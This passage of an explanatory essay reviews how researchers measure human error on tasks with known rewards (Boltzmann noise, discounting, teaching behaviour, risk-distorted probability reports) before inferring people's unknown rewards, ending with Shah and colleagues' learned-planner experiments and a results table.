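# Measuring human error on tasks with known goals before inferring unknown rewards

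## Why goals and mistakes are hard to tell apart, and how a known goal helps

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, watches someone choose between options, drive a route or correct a robot, and searches for a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed the practice separately, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace how the two fields reached much the same equations. The largest real-world application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the recommended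 routes by 16 to 24%.

But people do not always do what serves them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people always act sensibly to get what they want would have to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over late papers. A more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long a task will take. But an observer can prefer that explanation only by knowing something about how people make mistakes.

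One way to acquire such knowledge is to begin with known-goal tasks, in which the experimenter sets the reward function and tells the participant what it is, for instance that every parcel delivered earns one point. Any shortfall is then error, and the experimenter can measure its size and direction. After this calibration phase, the experimenter holds the error estimate fixed and infers unstated rewards. This procedure is called two-stage estimation. The main alternative, joint estimation, fits error and reward together from the same behaviour.

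### A formula for noisy choice

Much of the work on reward inference describes error with a single number. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. For two options A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the better option. For any β in between, mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers much more than explicit choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken, and switching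 a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on.

Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the logarithm gives a simpler form:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × [r(A) − r(B)]

An observer can estimate the left side by counting choices. The right side is β times the quantity of interest, the difference in reward.

Mistakes of this kind are useful because they show how much better one option is than another. Someone who never errs picks A every time, whether it is better by one point or by ten, while a Boltzmann-rational person picks it more often the better it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves, for a specially constructed problem, that a perfectly rational person's behaviour can carry no information about the reward where a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely.

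The randomness in people's choices may not be error. In the economists' derivation, as Rawat and Rust explain it, each person always takes the best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. This gives the same choice probabilities as a model in which people make mistakes. So a low β estimated from everyday behaviour may mean that a person is careless or that the data leave out some of their tastes. A known-goal task makes the second explanation less likely, because the experimenter has stated everything that is supposed to count.

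### One measurement, two unknowns

Suppose a participant chooses between two options, one worth one point more than the other, and picks the better one 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Dividing by the one-point difference gives a β of about 1. She then chooses between A and B, whose values to her are unknown, and picks A 88% of the time. The odds are about 7.3 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 2. With β at 1, A is worth about 2 points more to her than B.

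Her choices between A and B determine only the product of β and the difference in points, which is 2. A β of 1 and a difference of 2 give that product, and so do a β of 0.5 and a difference of 4. If her β on this task is 0.5, perhaps because she finds it duller, A is worth 4 points more than B, and the observer who carried over the value of 1 has estimated half the true difference.

Collecting more choices makes the estimate of the product more precise but leaves the two factors as uncertain as before. Xing (2026) proves this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, both for whole sets of comparisons and for the information in a single answer. Other measurements, such as response times, can help. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so response times held information about the size of the gap that single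 choices almost entirely lacked.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, face the same confound in competitive games, where a steady player with little at stake and an erratic player with much at stake behave alike. They resolve it by assuming the overall size of the rewards. A known-goal task replaces that assumption with a measurement of β, provided that β stays the same when the task changes.

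### When a wrong β matters

If an observer assumes a β that is too high by some factor, every reward difference they infer is too small by the same factor. Suppose the observer infers that A is worth 2 more than B, and B 1 more than C. If the true β is half the assumed one, the differences are really 4 and 2. In one-step choices, a wrong β therefore changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the inferred reward also puts all policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation) in the right order over many steps, whichever β the observer assumes. Virk and colleagues found something similar in simulation. When they misstated the size of the rewards by up to a factor of ten, they recovered the relative weights about as well as before, and only the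 scale was off.

Calibrating β helps little when someone only needs to know which option is best and the data come from one kind of choice with one level of noise. This may be part of why engineers who train language models on human preferences can treat β as one fixed setting for the overall noisiness of the feedback, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes as the standard approach.

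Scale matters when the observer has to decide how sure to be. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that A is 2 points better than B or 2 points worse, then sees the person pick A once. The observer should be 88% sure that A is better if β is 1, and 98% sure if β is 2. If the choice was a mistake, the observer with the higher β is more confident in the wrong answer and will need more evidence to correct it. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low, because the inference settles on a few reward functions too early, and after a mistake the true one may not be among them.

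Combining evidence adds a further risk, because the guarantee about rankings holds only if one β applies throughout. Xing gives an example with three items worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The person attends closely when comparing the second item with the third, and barely at all when the first is involved. She might pick the first item over each of the others 60% of the time, and the second over the third 88% of the time. She chooses the better item more often than not in every comparison. Yet an observer who fits a single β to these answers ranks the second item above the first, because the second is chosen so often over the third that it seems very valuable. The same kind of error can occur when an observer pools comparisons with demonstrations or corrections and people are more reliable at one than at another.

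The same preference rate can also reflect different gaps in different people. In the experiment with response times, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had chosen the angles, so they knew both the right answer and the size of the gap. Per step of angular distance, β ranged from 0.45 for the least reliable participant to 2.70 for the most reliable. A 73% preference would therefore imply a gap of 2.2 steps for the least reliable participant and less than 0.4 for the most reliable. The spread may be different for preferences than for judgements of angle, but a sixfold range is too large to ignore when comparing how much people want something.

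Scale also matters when planning over several steps. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, the value of a future state depends partly on noise. A state with two equally good options is worth 0.69/β more than either option alone, which is 0.69 points if β is 1 and 1.39 if it is 0.5. While every reward is unknown, all these quantities scale together and the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking can change once some rewards are in known units. Suppose a robot can fetch either A or B for the participant in the example, A is three steps further away, and each step subtracts one point. If A is worth 2 points more than B, the robot should bring B. If A is worth 4 points more, it should bring A.

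### A bias is a different kind of error

A systematic bias pushes choices in a consistent direction rather than scattering them around the better option as noise does, so no value of β can describe it. For example, suppose a game pays out all points at the end, so that a point earned late is worth as much as one earned early, but a participant is indifferent between 10 points now and 20 points three steps later. If she shrinks the value of a reward by a constant factor γ for each step of delay, then 20 × γ³ = 10, so γ is about 0.79.

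Later she is indifferent between 10 points now and a prize three steps away whose value to her is unknown. An observer who knows her discount factor infers that the prize is worth 20, while one who ignores it infers 10, half the true value. The error grows with the delay, from about a fifth of the value for a prize one step away to three quarters for a prize six steps away, so the observer can also rank options wrongly. If she is offered 12 points now or a prize worth 20 in three steps, she compares 12 with 10 and, with β at 1, takes the 12 points 88% of the time. An observer who can adjust only β will conclude that the prize is worth less than 12, and more data will only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

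Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, the inferred reward can in the worst case be almost unrelated to the true one. This is possible because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, even when β is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour determines the reward function only up to a few kinds of change, including potential shaping. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any path, leaving the person's choices unchanged, but only under the right discount factor. Under another one, they leave a remainder equal to the bonus times the gap between the two factors. Since the bonus can be any size, a tiny gap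 can still leave a large remainder.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer candidate reward functions may avoid it, and in the example above, where only prizes carry reward, the value of a prize three steps away is off by only half. The result still matters for designing a calibration phase, because an experimenter who uses only immediate choices will get a good estimate of β but learn nothing about discounting, and an error about discounting does more harm than an error about β.

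### Any behaviour fits any goal

Noise and discounting are two of many possible errors, and an observer cannot learn the whole pattern of error from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The observer sees the behaviour and has to recover both the reward function and the planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function and a situation into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

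The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. This planner fits the data perfectly when paired with any reward function, so the data cannot rule any of them out. Further observation would not help, because the observer is already assumed to know exactly how the person behaves. The observer also has no safe policy, because for any policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

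Scientists often resolve difficulties like this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found that preferring shorter programs favours the wrong candidates. Some of the shortest programs describe a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, a person who wants exactly what she does at each moment, or a person who hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a believable account, with anchoring effects and planning fallacies in the right proportions, needs far more detail. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function, so that the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to the program's length. They conclude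 that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that no amount of observation could supply.

Known goals can rule out three explanations of a person's choices. The participant who picked the better option 73% of the time for points cannot have wanted points while trying to avoid them, because the Boltzmann formula gives such a person a β of −1 and predicts that they would pick the better option 27% of the time. Her mistakes also rule out the idea that people want exactly what they do, because the experimenter fixed the reward function beforehand and 27% of her choices went against it. A planner that ignores rewards is compatible with her choices on a single known-goal task, but it is ruled out if the experimenter changes the goal without changing the situation and her behaviour changes to match.

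Known-goal tasks alone cannot rule out planners that work one way on those tasks and another way entirely elsewhere. Someone might pursue points diligently in the laboratory and defeat her own purposes everywhere else, and the calibration data would look the same. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they add a preference for simple planners. They call the assumption strong, since people may well have special habits for special domains. It is also not enough by itself, because without known goals, or some presumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, the reversed explanation fits every task equally well.

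### Giving someone a goal

All of this assumes that the participant has the goal the experimenter announced. The cheapest way to give participants that goal is to tell them which outcome counts as better and ask them to act accordingly. Experimental economists usually pay participants for better outcomes. The economist Vernon Smith (1976) set out the theory behind this, called induced value, in *Experimental economics*. It assumes only that a person given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much they pay will take the one that pays more. An experimenter who exchanges points for cash can therefore make participants want points, whatever they think of the points themselves.

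In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave people a card that they could exchange for $2, then measured its value to them with a standard procedure. The owner names the lowest price she would accept, and an offer is drawn at random. If the offer is high enough, she sells at the offer, not at the price she named, so her best answer for this card is $2. The measured values departed from $2, in patterns that researchers often cite as evidence of unusual preferences. Cason and Plott traced the departure to a mistake. Some participants seem to have taken the procedure for an auction in which the seller receives the price she names, where asking for more makes sense. If the card had been a coffee mug, whose value to its owner is unknown, nobody could have told this mistake from an unusual preference. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated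 the results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*.

One mistake does not explain every odd valuation. The experiment in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) used an item of known monetary value to identify participants who understood a version of the procedure. These participants still showed the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. Their effect could be a genuine preference or a different kind of error, and the known-value item cannot be used to tell which.

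Participants may also understand the goal but not care much about it. Smith's premise applies to costless choices, and thinking hard takes effort. A participant who earns a cent per point may reasonably settle for a quick answer, or may mainly want to finish and go home. The premise also guarantees only that more money is better, not how much better, so β and the scale of reward are still confounded in the calibration phase. A participant who cares half as much about each point has the same choice probabilities as one who cares fully and is half as reliable. Raising the pay per point is one way to tell lack of skill from lack of effort. Someone who lacks skill should keep making the same mistakes, while someone who was not trying should make fewer.

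## Earlier designs in psychology and economics

Parts of two-stage estimation predate its use in machine learning. Psychologists have fitted noise parameters to people's judgements about goals and watched people pursue assigned goals. Economists have measured how people distort their answers when the right answer is known, and used the result to correct other answers. These designs differ in whose error the researchers measured and in whether the researchers then learned anything new.

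### The noise that observers expect

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied how people infer someone else's goal. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with a wall rising from the bottom edge. The wall was solid in some versions and had a gap the alien could pass through in others. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

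Participants' ratings depended on what else the alien could have done. When the wall was solid, the shortest routes to A and B both went round it, so an alien going round it might equally want either. When the wall had a gap, an alien that wanted B could have saved time by going through. Participants who saw the alien go round anyway rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

Baker and colleagues reproduced such ratings by running a planner in reverse. The planner charges the alien 1 unit for each straight step and about 1.4 for each diagonal one until it reaches its goal. Given a goal, it works out what each possible move would cost in the end and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among them. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given the path:

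P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The lower the β an observer assumes, the more readily she attributes a detour to carelessness. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the alien can only go round the wall or through the gap, and that A and B are equally likely beforehand. If it wants A, the two routes are equally long. If it wants B, the gap saves two steps. With β at 2, an alien that wants B goes round only 2% of the time, so an observer who sees it go round should be 97% sure that it wants A. With β at 0.5, an alien that wants B goes round 27% of the time, and the observer should be only 65% sure.

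To choose β, Baker and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the participants' average ratings. The best β was 0.5 when the model allowed the alien only one goal, because any detour then had to be treated as noise. It rose to 2.0 when the model allowed the alien to change goals, and the correlation with the ratings rose from about 0.82 to 0.97.

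The best β also depended on the task. In a second experiment, 16 people watched each path to its end and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The paths came from the first experiment, but the best β for the model with changing goals fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have expected erratic aliens because the instructions now mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, and that judging in retrospect may have been harder. In a third experiment, 23 people predicted which of two routes an alien would take next. The best β was 5.0, for a model in which the alien could have a stop to make on the way. The paths were less noisy, and the model could treat the stops as deliberate.

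The fitted values of β describe how much carelessness the participants expected of the alien, mixed with their uncertainty about their own ratings. A participant who thinks aliens are erratic and one who avoids the ends of the rating scale can both lower the estimate. The values don't measure an actor's error, because the aliens made none. The experimenters drew each path, choosing which goal it led to and whether it went around the wall or through it. The participants never had to find their own way through a maze, so the values don't measure how well they would do that either. The data also left β uncertain, since a range of values around the best one fitted the ratings almost as well.

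An observer's expectations could still match how people behave. Baker and colleagues proposed testing a similar idea by measuring how the observers themselves plan in the same mazes, then checking whether reversing those measured plans predicts their judgements of others. That would require a known-goal task, which they left to future work.

### Doing a task and showing it

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues put people in the maze and told them the reward function. They recruited 60 people online and kept the data from 58. Each participant moved across a grid of tiles towards a goal worth 10 points, and each point was worth two cents. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or dangerous, with a 2-point penalty for every visit to a dangerous tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. After practising with all eight,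 participants played without feedback, knowing which colours were safe.

One group only had to do the task, while the other also had to demonstrate it. The demonstrators knew that an observer would watch their route, apply what they had learned from it to a different grid, and earn points that counted towards the demonstrator's bonus.

The two groups won about the same number of points but took different routes. People showing the task revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing it. They wandered through several safe colours when one would have been enough, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Once they reached a coloured tile, 87% of their remaining visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the other group. A route that stays on white tiles reaches the goal equally well, but a learner watching it finds out nothing about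 which colours are safe.

People adapted their routes even when they had little need to. In a separate experiment, the reward was at one of three marked places, and anyone watching could see which one the participant reached. For two of the places, approaching from one particular side left little doubt that the participant was heading there. Participants who were showing a partner the reward's location used that side on 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only collecting the reward.

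These results expose a weakness in known-goal tasks. If an experimenter fits β to someone demonstrating the task, and assumes she cares only about the announced tile values and reaching the goal promptly, the experimenter will mistake her deliberate loops for errors and estimate too low a β. Participants who suspect that someone will learn from their behaviour may also loop deliberately, whatever the instructions say about points.

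Ho and colleagues compared the ordinary noisy planner with a model of deliberate teaching. In the teaching model, the learner assumes that she is watching a Boltzmann-rational person do the task, and the demonstrator chooses routes with that learner in mind:

P(route | reward function) ∝ P(learner infers that reward function | route)^α

The number α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative routes. At zero she picks a route at random, and as α grows she more reliably picks the route most likely to lead the learner to the right answer. The teaching model fitted people's routes better than the ordinary planner when they were showing the task, but worse when they were just doing it. Ho and colleagues had fitted the ordinary planner's noise level to the data, so extra randomness alone could not explain the difference.

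Ho and colleagues then gave the routes, but not the reward functions behind them, to a standard program for inferring rewards. The program recovered the reward functions more accurately from people who were showing the task, even though it had no model of teaching. But an observer could not have reused the parameters that Ho and colleagues estimated, because they fitted separate values for each of the eight reward functions. The observer would need to know the reward function before choosing which values to use to infer it.

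### Assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used the routes from the coloured-tile experiment to find out how much worse a robot does when it misjudges the person it is watching. They call a person literal if she simply does the task and pedagogic if she teaches it. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

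They illustrate the difference with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks both rules equally likely and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal should become 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she was just walking home, the second robot has ruled out a possibility that may well be true. A robot that assumes a literal person but watches a teacher makes the milder error of remaining unsure. Setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low for much the same reason.

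Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the person and the robot share a payoff, a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal person. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help. A pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to suit a literal robot, so she does at least as well with that robot as a literal person would. Her teaching only has to be no worse than not teaching for the proof to hold.

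For the test on real routes, Milli and Dragan fixed the noise and teaching parameters at values that earlier researchers had found to match the participants' demonstrations. Each robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, then observed a route and chose the most probable reward function. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task, as the proof would suggest. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Its worse results with real teachers must therefore have come from how those teachers departed from the model.

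Some of the people showing the task were not really teaching. The literal model described 89.7% of the people doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switch between the two styles from one move to the next. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone switched at the average rate, but only 90% of the time when each simulated person switched at the rate estimated for a real participant. Using the average rate therefore missed errors caused by variation between people.

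Even at 90%, however, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, and with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in unidentified ways. The teaching model gave the robot no advantage even though it was among the best available and its parameters came from the same demonstrations. This is a reason not to rely on an elaborate error model merely because it fits calibration data well.

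A model that predicts people better may not solve this problem. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, its inferences did not improve, even though that model fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure one. They also constructed an example in which better prediction makes inference worse. In a version with everyday labels, an observer has records of nine trips. Three were to a person's home, two by the left-hand road and one by the middle road. Six were to a shop, two by the middle road and four by the right-hand road.

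One model has the frequencies exactly right, with a third of shop trips taking the middle road. Another wrongly has two thirds taking it. The accurate model makes the recorded routes four times as probable. If an observer has to guess the destination of a trip by the middle road, and thinks home and shop equally likely beforehand, the accurate model doesn't help, because under it people take that road equally often for both destinations. Under the inaccurate model, the shop is twice as likely as home, which matches the records, where two of the three trips by that road were to the shop. Over those three trips, the inaccurate model gives the true destinations a joint probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.125 under the accurate one.

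The inaccurate model gives the better answer only because the observer has made another mistake. Trips to the shop were twice as common as trips home, but the observer started by treating them as equally likely. The model's error about roads happens to cancel this error about destinations. With the right starting odds, the accurate model also makes the shop twice as likely as home, while the inaccurate one makes it four times as likely. The example shows that measuring human error more accurately can make the final answer worse when another part of the inference is wrong. This is not an argument against accurate measurement, but researchers should test a calibrated model on the inferences it produces as well as on how well it predicts behaviour.

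### Correcting reported probabilities with dice

Economists have a version of the problem in which the unknown quantity is a belief. An experimenter can ask people how likely they think an event is, and can pay for accuracy to encourage careful answers, but the payment itself may distort the answers. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) presents a method for correcting them. *A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extends the theory behind such corrections to people who do not simply maximise their expected payment, and reports an experimental test of the result.

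The usual payment is the quadratic scoring rule. If someone reports a probability r, written as a fraction, her score is

10,000 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens, and 10,000 × [1 − r²] if it does not.

A report of 30% therefore earns 5,100 points if the event happens and 9,100 if it does not. Anyone who wants the highest average score should report exactly what she believes. Offerman and colleagues explained this to participants with an example about snow in Amsterdam. If it snowed there in March in 35 of 100 years, reporting 35% every year would earn 772,500 points in total, and reporting 30% would earn 770,000.

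In this example, a report that is off by five percentage points lowers the total by only about a third of one percent. A participant who dislikes risk has a reason to accept that loss, because a report of 50% earns 7,500 points whether or not the event happens. The closer her report is to 50%, the less her payment depends on luck. An experimenter who treats her reports as her true beliefs will think she is less sure than she is.

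In the experiment, participants saw graphs of real share prices from the Amsterdam exchange for January to June of an unnamed year. For each of 100 statements, they reported the probability that the price at the end of December lay in a marked range. The right answers are unknown because they depend on what the participant believes. Participants then judged 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, which together gave a number from 1 to 100. The statement that the number will lie between 1 and 25, for instance, has a probability of exactly 25%. The dice statements served as the calibration phase, although participants did them last.

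The payment was the same in both parts. Some participants earned money for one statement drawn at random from the 120, and others for their total score, with a maximum of €20 either way. Luck largely evens out over 120 statements, so a cautious person has less reason to shift their answers towards 50% when every statement counts. A distortion measured under one scheme may therefore not apply under the other. Another group received instructions that asked for "a number" and never mentioned probability.

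With the dice, the 93 participants should have reported 50% for 5% of the statements, but they did so 15.3% of the time.

To correct a report, the experimenter has to work out which belief would have led this person to give it. For someone who weighs probabilities correctly but cares less about each extra point the more she already has, the answer is

p / (1 − p) = [r / (1 − r)] × [U′(1 − r²) / U′(1 − (1 − r)²)]

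Here p is her belief, r is her report, and U′(x) is how much she values a little more payment when she already has x, with the maximum score set to 1. The odds she believes equal her reported odds multiplied by the value to her of an extra point if the event doesn't happen, divided by its value to her if the event does happen.

In one derivation, Offerman and colleagues use a curve in which the value of an extra point is proportional to x^(−1.26). If a participant with that curve reports 70%, she scores 9,100 if the event happens and 5,100 if it does not. An extra point is worth (0.91 / 0.51)^1.26, or about 2.07, times as much to her at the lower score as at the higher one. Multiplying this ratio by her reported odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, gives odds of 4.84, or a probability of 83%.

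So she believes the event is 83% likely but reports 70%. On the same curve, a report of 60% corresponds to a belief of 68%, a report of 80% to 93%, and a report of 30% to 17%. The experimenter estimates the curve from the dice, where p is known, and applies it to the share prices, where only r is known. The full method also allows for probability weighting, a systematic bias in which people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. This adds a second curve, which the experimenter inverts in the same way.

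The correction can also change what the experimenter concludes about a participant. Suppose this participant thinks that a share price is equally likely to end the year in each of three ranges that cover every possibility. She should report about 33% for each, but caution leads her to report about 41%, and the three reports add up to 122%. Taken literally, they suggest that she does not understand probability. After correction, each report is about 33% and the total is 100%. The experimenter can check whether reports add up to 100% even for share prices, where no individual answer is known.

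Some people report 50% for a whole range of beliefs because they value the certain 7,500 points more than the small gain from being precise. The distortion curve is then flat around 50%, so it cannot be inverted there. A report of 50% shows only that the belief lies somewhere in that range, and better calibration cannot recover the exact belief.

The correction also relies on people treating questions about share prices and dice alike. Many people prefer betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Someone with this preference may stay closer to 50% on share prices than on dice, even when she thinks the events are equally likely. A curve estimated on dice would not remove that extra caution, so the experimenter would mistake the caution for doubt about the event. Offerman and colleagues treat this partly as an opportunity, because economists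 can use the corrected reports to measure attitudes to ambiguity. But they cannot infer both a belief and an attitude to ambiguity from a single report without a further assumption.

Of these designs, only the one with dice completes both stages for something the researchers did not already know, and it recovers a belief, not a reward function. Baker and colleagues never estimated the error of anyone pursuing a goal. Ho and colleagues studied people with known goals, and Milli and Dragan used fixed parameters to infer rewards. Those rewards were hidden only from the robot, so Milli and Dragan could check its answers. But the parameters came from the same people on the same tiles, which left open whether those parameters would have worked on a different task.

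## Learning a person's whole planning process from tasks with known rewards

In each of these designs, the researchers chose the form of the error in advance, then fitted a few numbers or a curve. If a person's mistakes take another form, no setting of the model will fit them. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by training a neural network on tasks with known rewards to imitate a demonstrator's whole planner, including its biases. They then used the network to infer rewards on other tasks. This appears to be the first full statement of two-stage estimation for a whole planner. However, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) had already used known rewards to learn people's mistaken beliefs about how a system moves.

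### Training the planner, then the reward

Shah and colleagues worked with grids in which some squares carry positive or negative reward. A demonstrator can move in four directions or stay put, and each move has some chance of failing and sending it sideways. The standard way to plan in such a grid is value iteration, which calculates how good each action is in each square:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

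The value Q of taking action a in square s is the immediate reward r plus the discount factor γ times the value of the best action a′ in the next square s′. A planner averages this sum over the squares where the move might lead, weighting each by its probability T. It repeats the calculation many times, and each round carries information about a reward roughly one square further.

A value iteration network is a neural network built to perform the same steps with adjustable numbers instead of fixed ones. For instance, if it is trained on the behavior of someone who underestimates risk, it can learn values of T under which moves rarely fail.

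Algorithm 1, as Shah and colleagues call their procedure, uses gradient descent twice. Gradient descent changes a set of numbers in small steps, each in the direction that reduces an error. In the calibration phase, the rewards are known and the network's parameters θ change:

θ = the parameters that minimise L(f_θ(known grids, known rewards), observed policies)

Here f_θ is the network, which turns a grid and a reward function into a policy, and L measures how badly that policy matches the demonstrator's. The program then freezes θ and turns to grids where it has only the demonstrator's policy. It starts with a guess at the reward on every square and adjusts the guess until the frozen network reproduces the behaviour:

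R = the rewards that minimise L(f_θ(new grids, R), observed policies)

A simplified case shows what the learned planner can add. Suppose a demonstrator divides each reward by one plus the number of steps to reach it. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay matters more the sooner it comes. A square worth 6 points lies on the way to one worth 10, which is two steps further. Five steps before the nearer square, the demonstrator compares 6/6 = 1 with 10/8 = 1.25 and sets off for the 10 points. One step before the nearer square, it compares 6/2 = 3 with 10/4 = 2.5 and stops at the 6. With a constant discount factor, it would prefer the same square from both places.

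Now suppose that on a new grid the demonstrator sets off for B from the same distance and again stops at A, two steps short. An observer who assumes optimal planning cannot explain both choices, but one who has learned this planner can. Setting off for B implies that B/8 is more than A/6, and stopping at A implies that B/4 is less than A/2, so B is worth between 1.33 and 2 times as much as A. A robot helping the demonstrator should therefore fetch B, even though the demonstrator never reached it.

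### What the method takes for granted

The inference works only if the demonstrator discounts in the same way on both grids. In practice, the method implements the assumption that people plan the same way in similar environments by training one network on all the grids, with a mild penalty on large parameters to keep the network simple. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2020) that there was no obvious way to state the assumption formally, because a planner that follows one rule on some grids and a different rule on others is still technically a single planner. The method instead relies on neural networks tending to find simple rules.

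The method also needs tasks with exactly known rewards, which Shah described as unrealistic in practice though useful for intuition. Filan was a little more hopeful and suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who weighs probabilities correctly, whereas two dollars may not be worth exactly twice as much as one dollar. The payment would not work as intended for people who weigh probabilities unevenly, a bias that Offerman and colleagues' correction allowed for.

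Shah and colleagues' second algorithm needs no known rewards and instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would suggest.

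### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators so that they could check the inferred rewards. One demonstrator planned optimally and five had biases. Two discounted hyperbolically. The naive one did not foresee that it would give in to a nearby reward, while the sophisticated one did and took a longer, riskier route to avoid temptation. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping and passed close to penalties, and an underconfident one made wide detours around them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

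The grids were random, 14 squares by 14, with seven rewarded squares. Algorithm 1 received 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for it and measured the plan's true reward as a share of the maximum.

They also trained the same network on simulated demonstrators that were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, whatever the real demonstrator was like. This fixed the network's assumptions but kept the quality of the planning roughly equal, so differences in score would come from the assumptions. They then replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The table gives the average percentage of the maximum reward for each method.

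| How the observer models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network started near optimal, no known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

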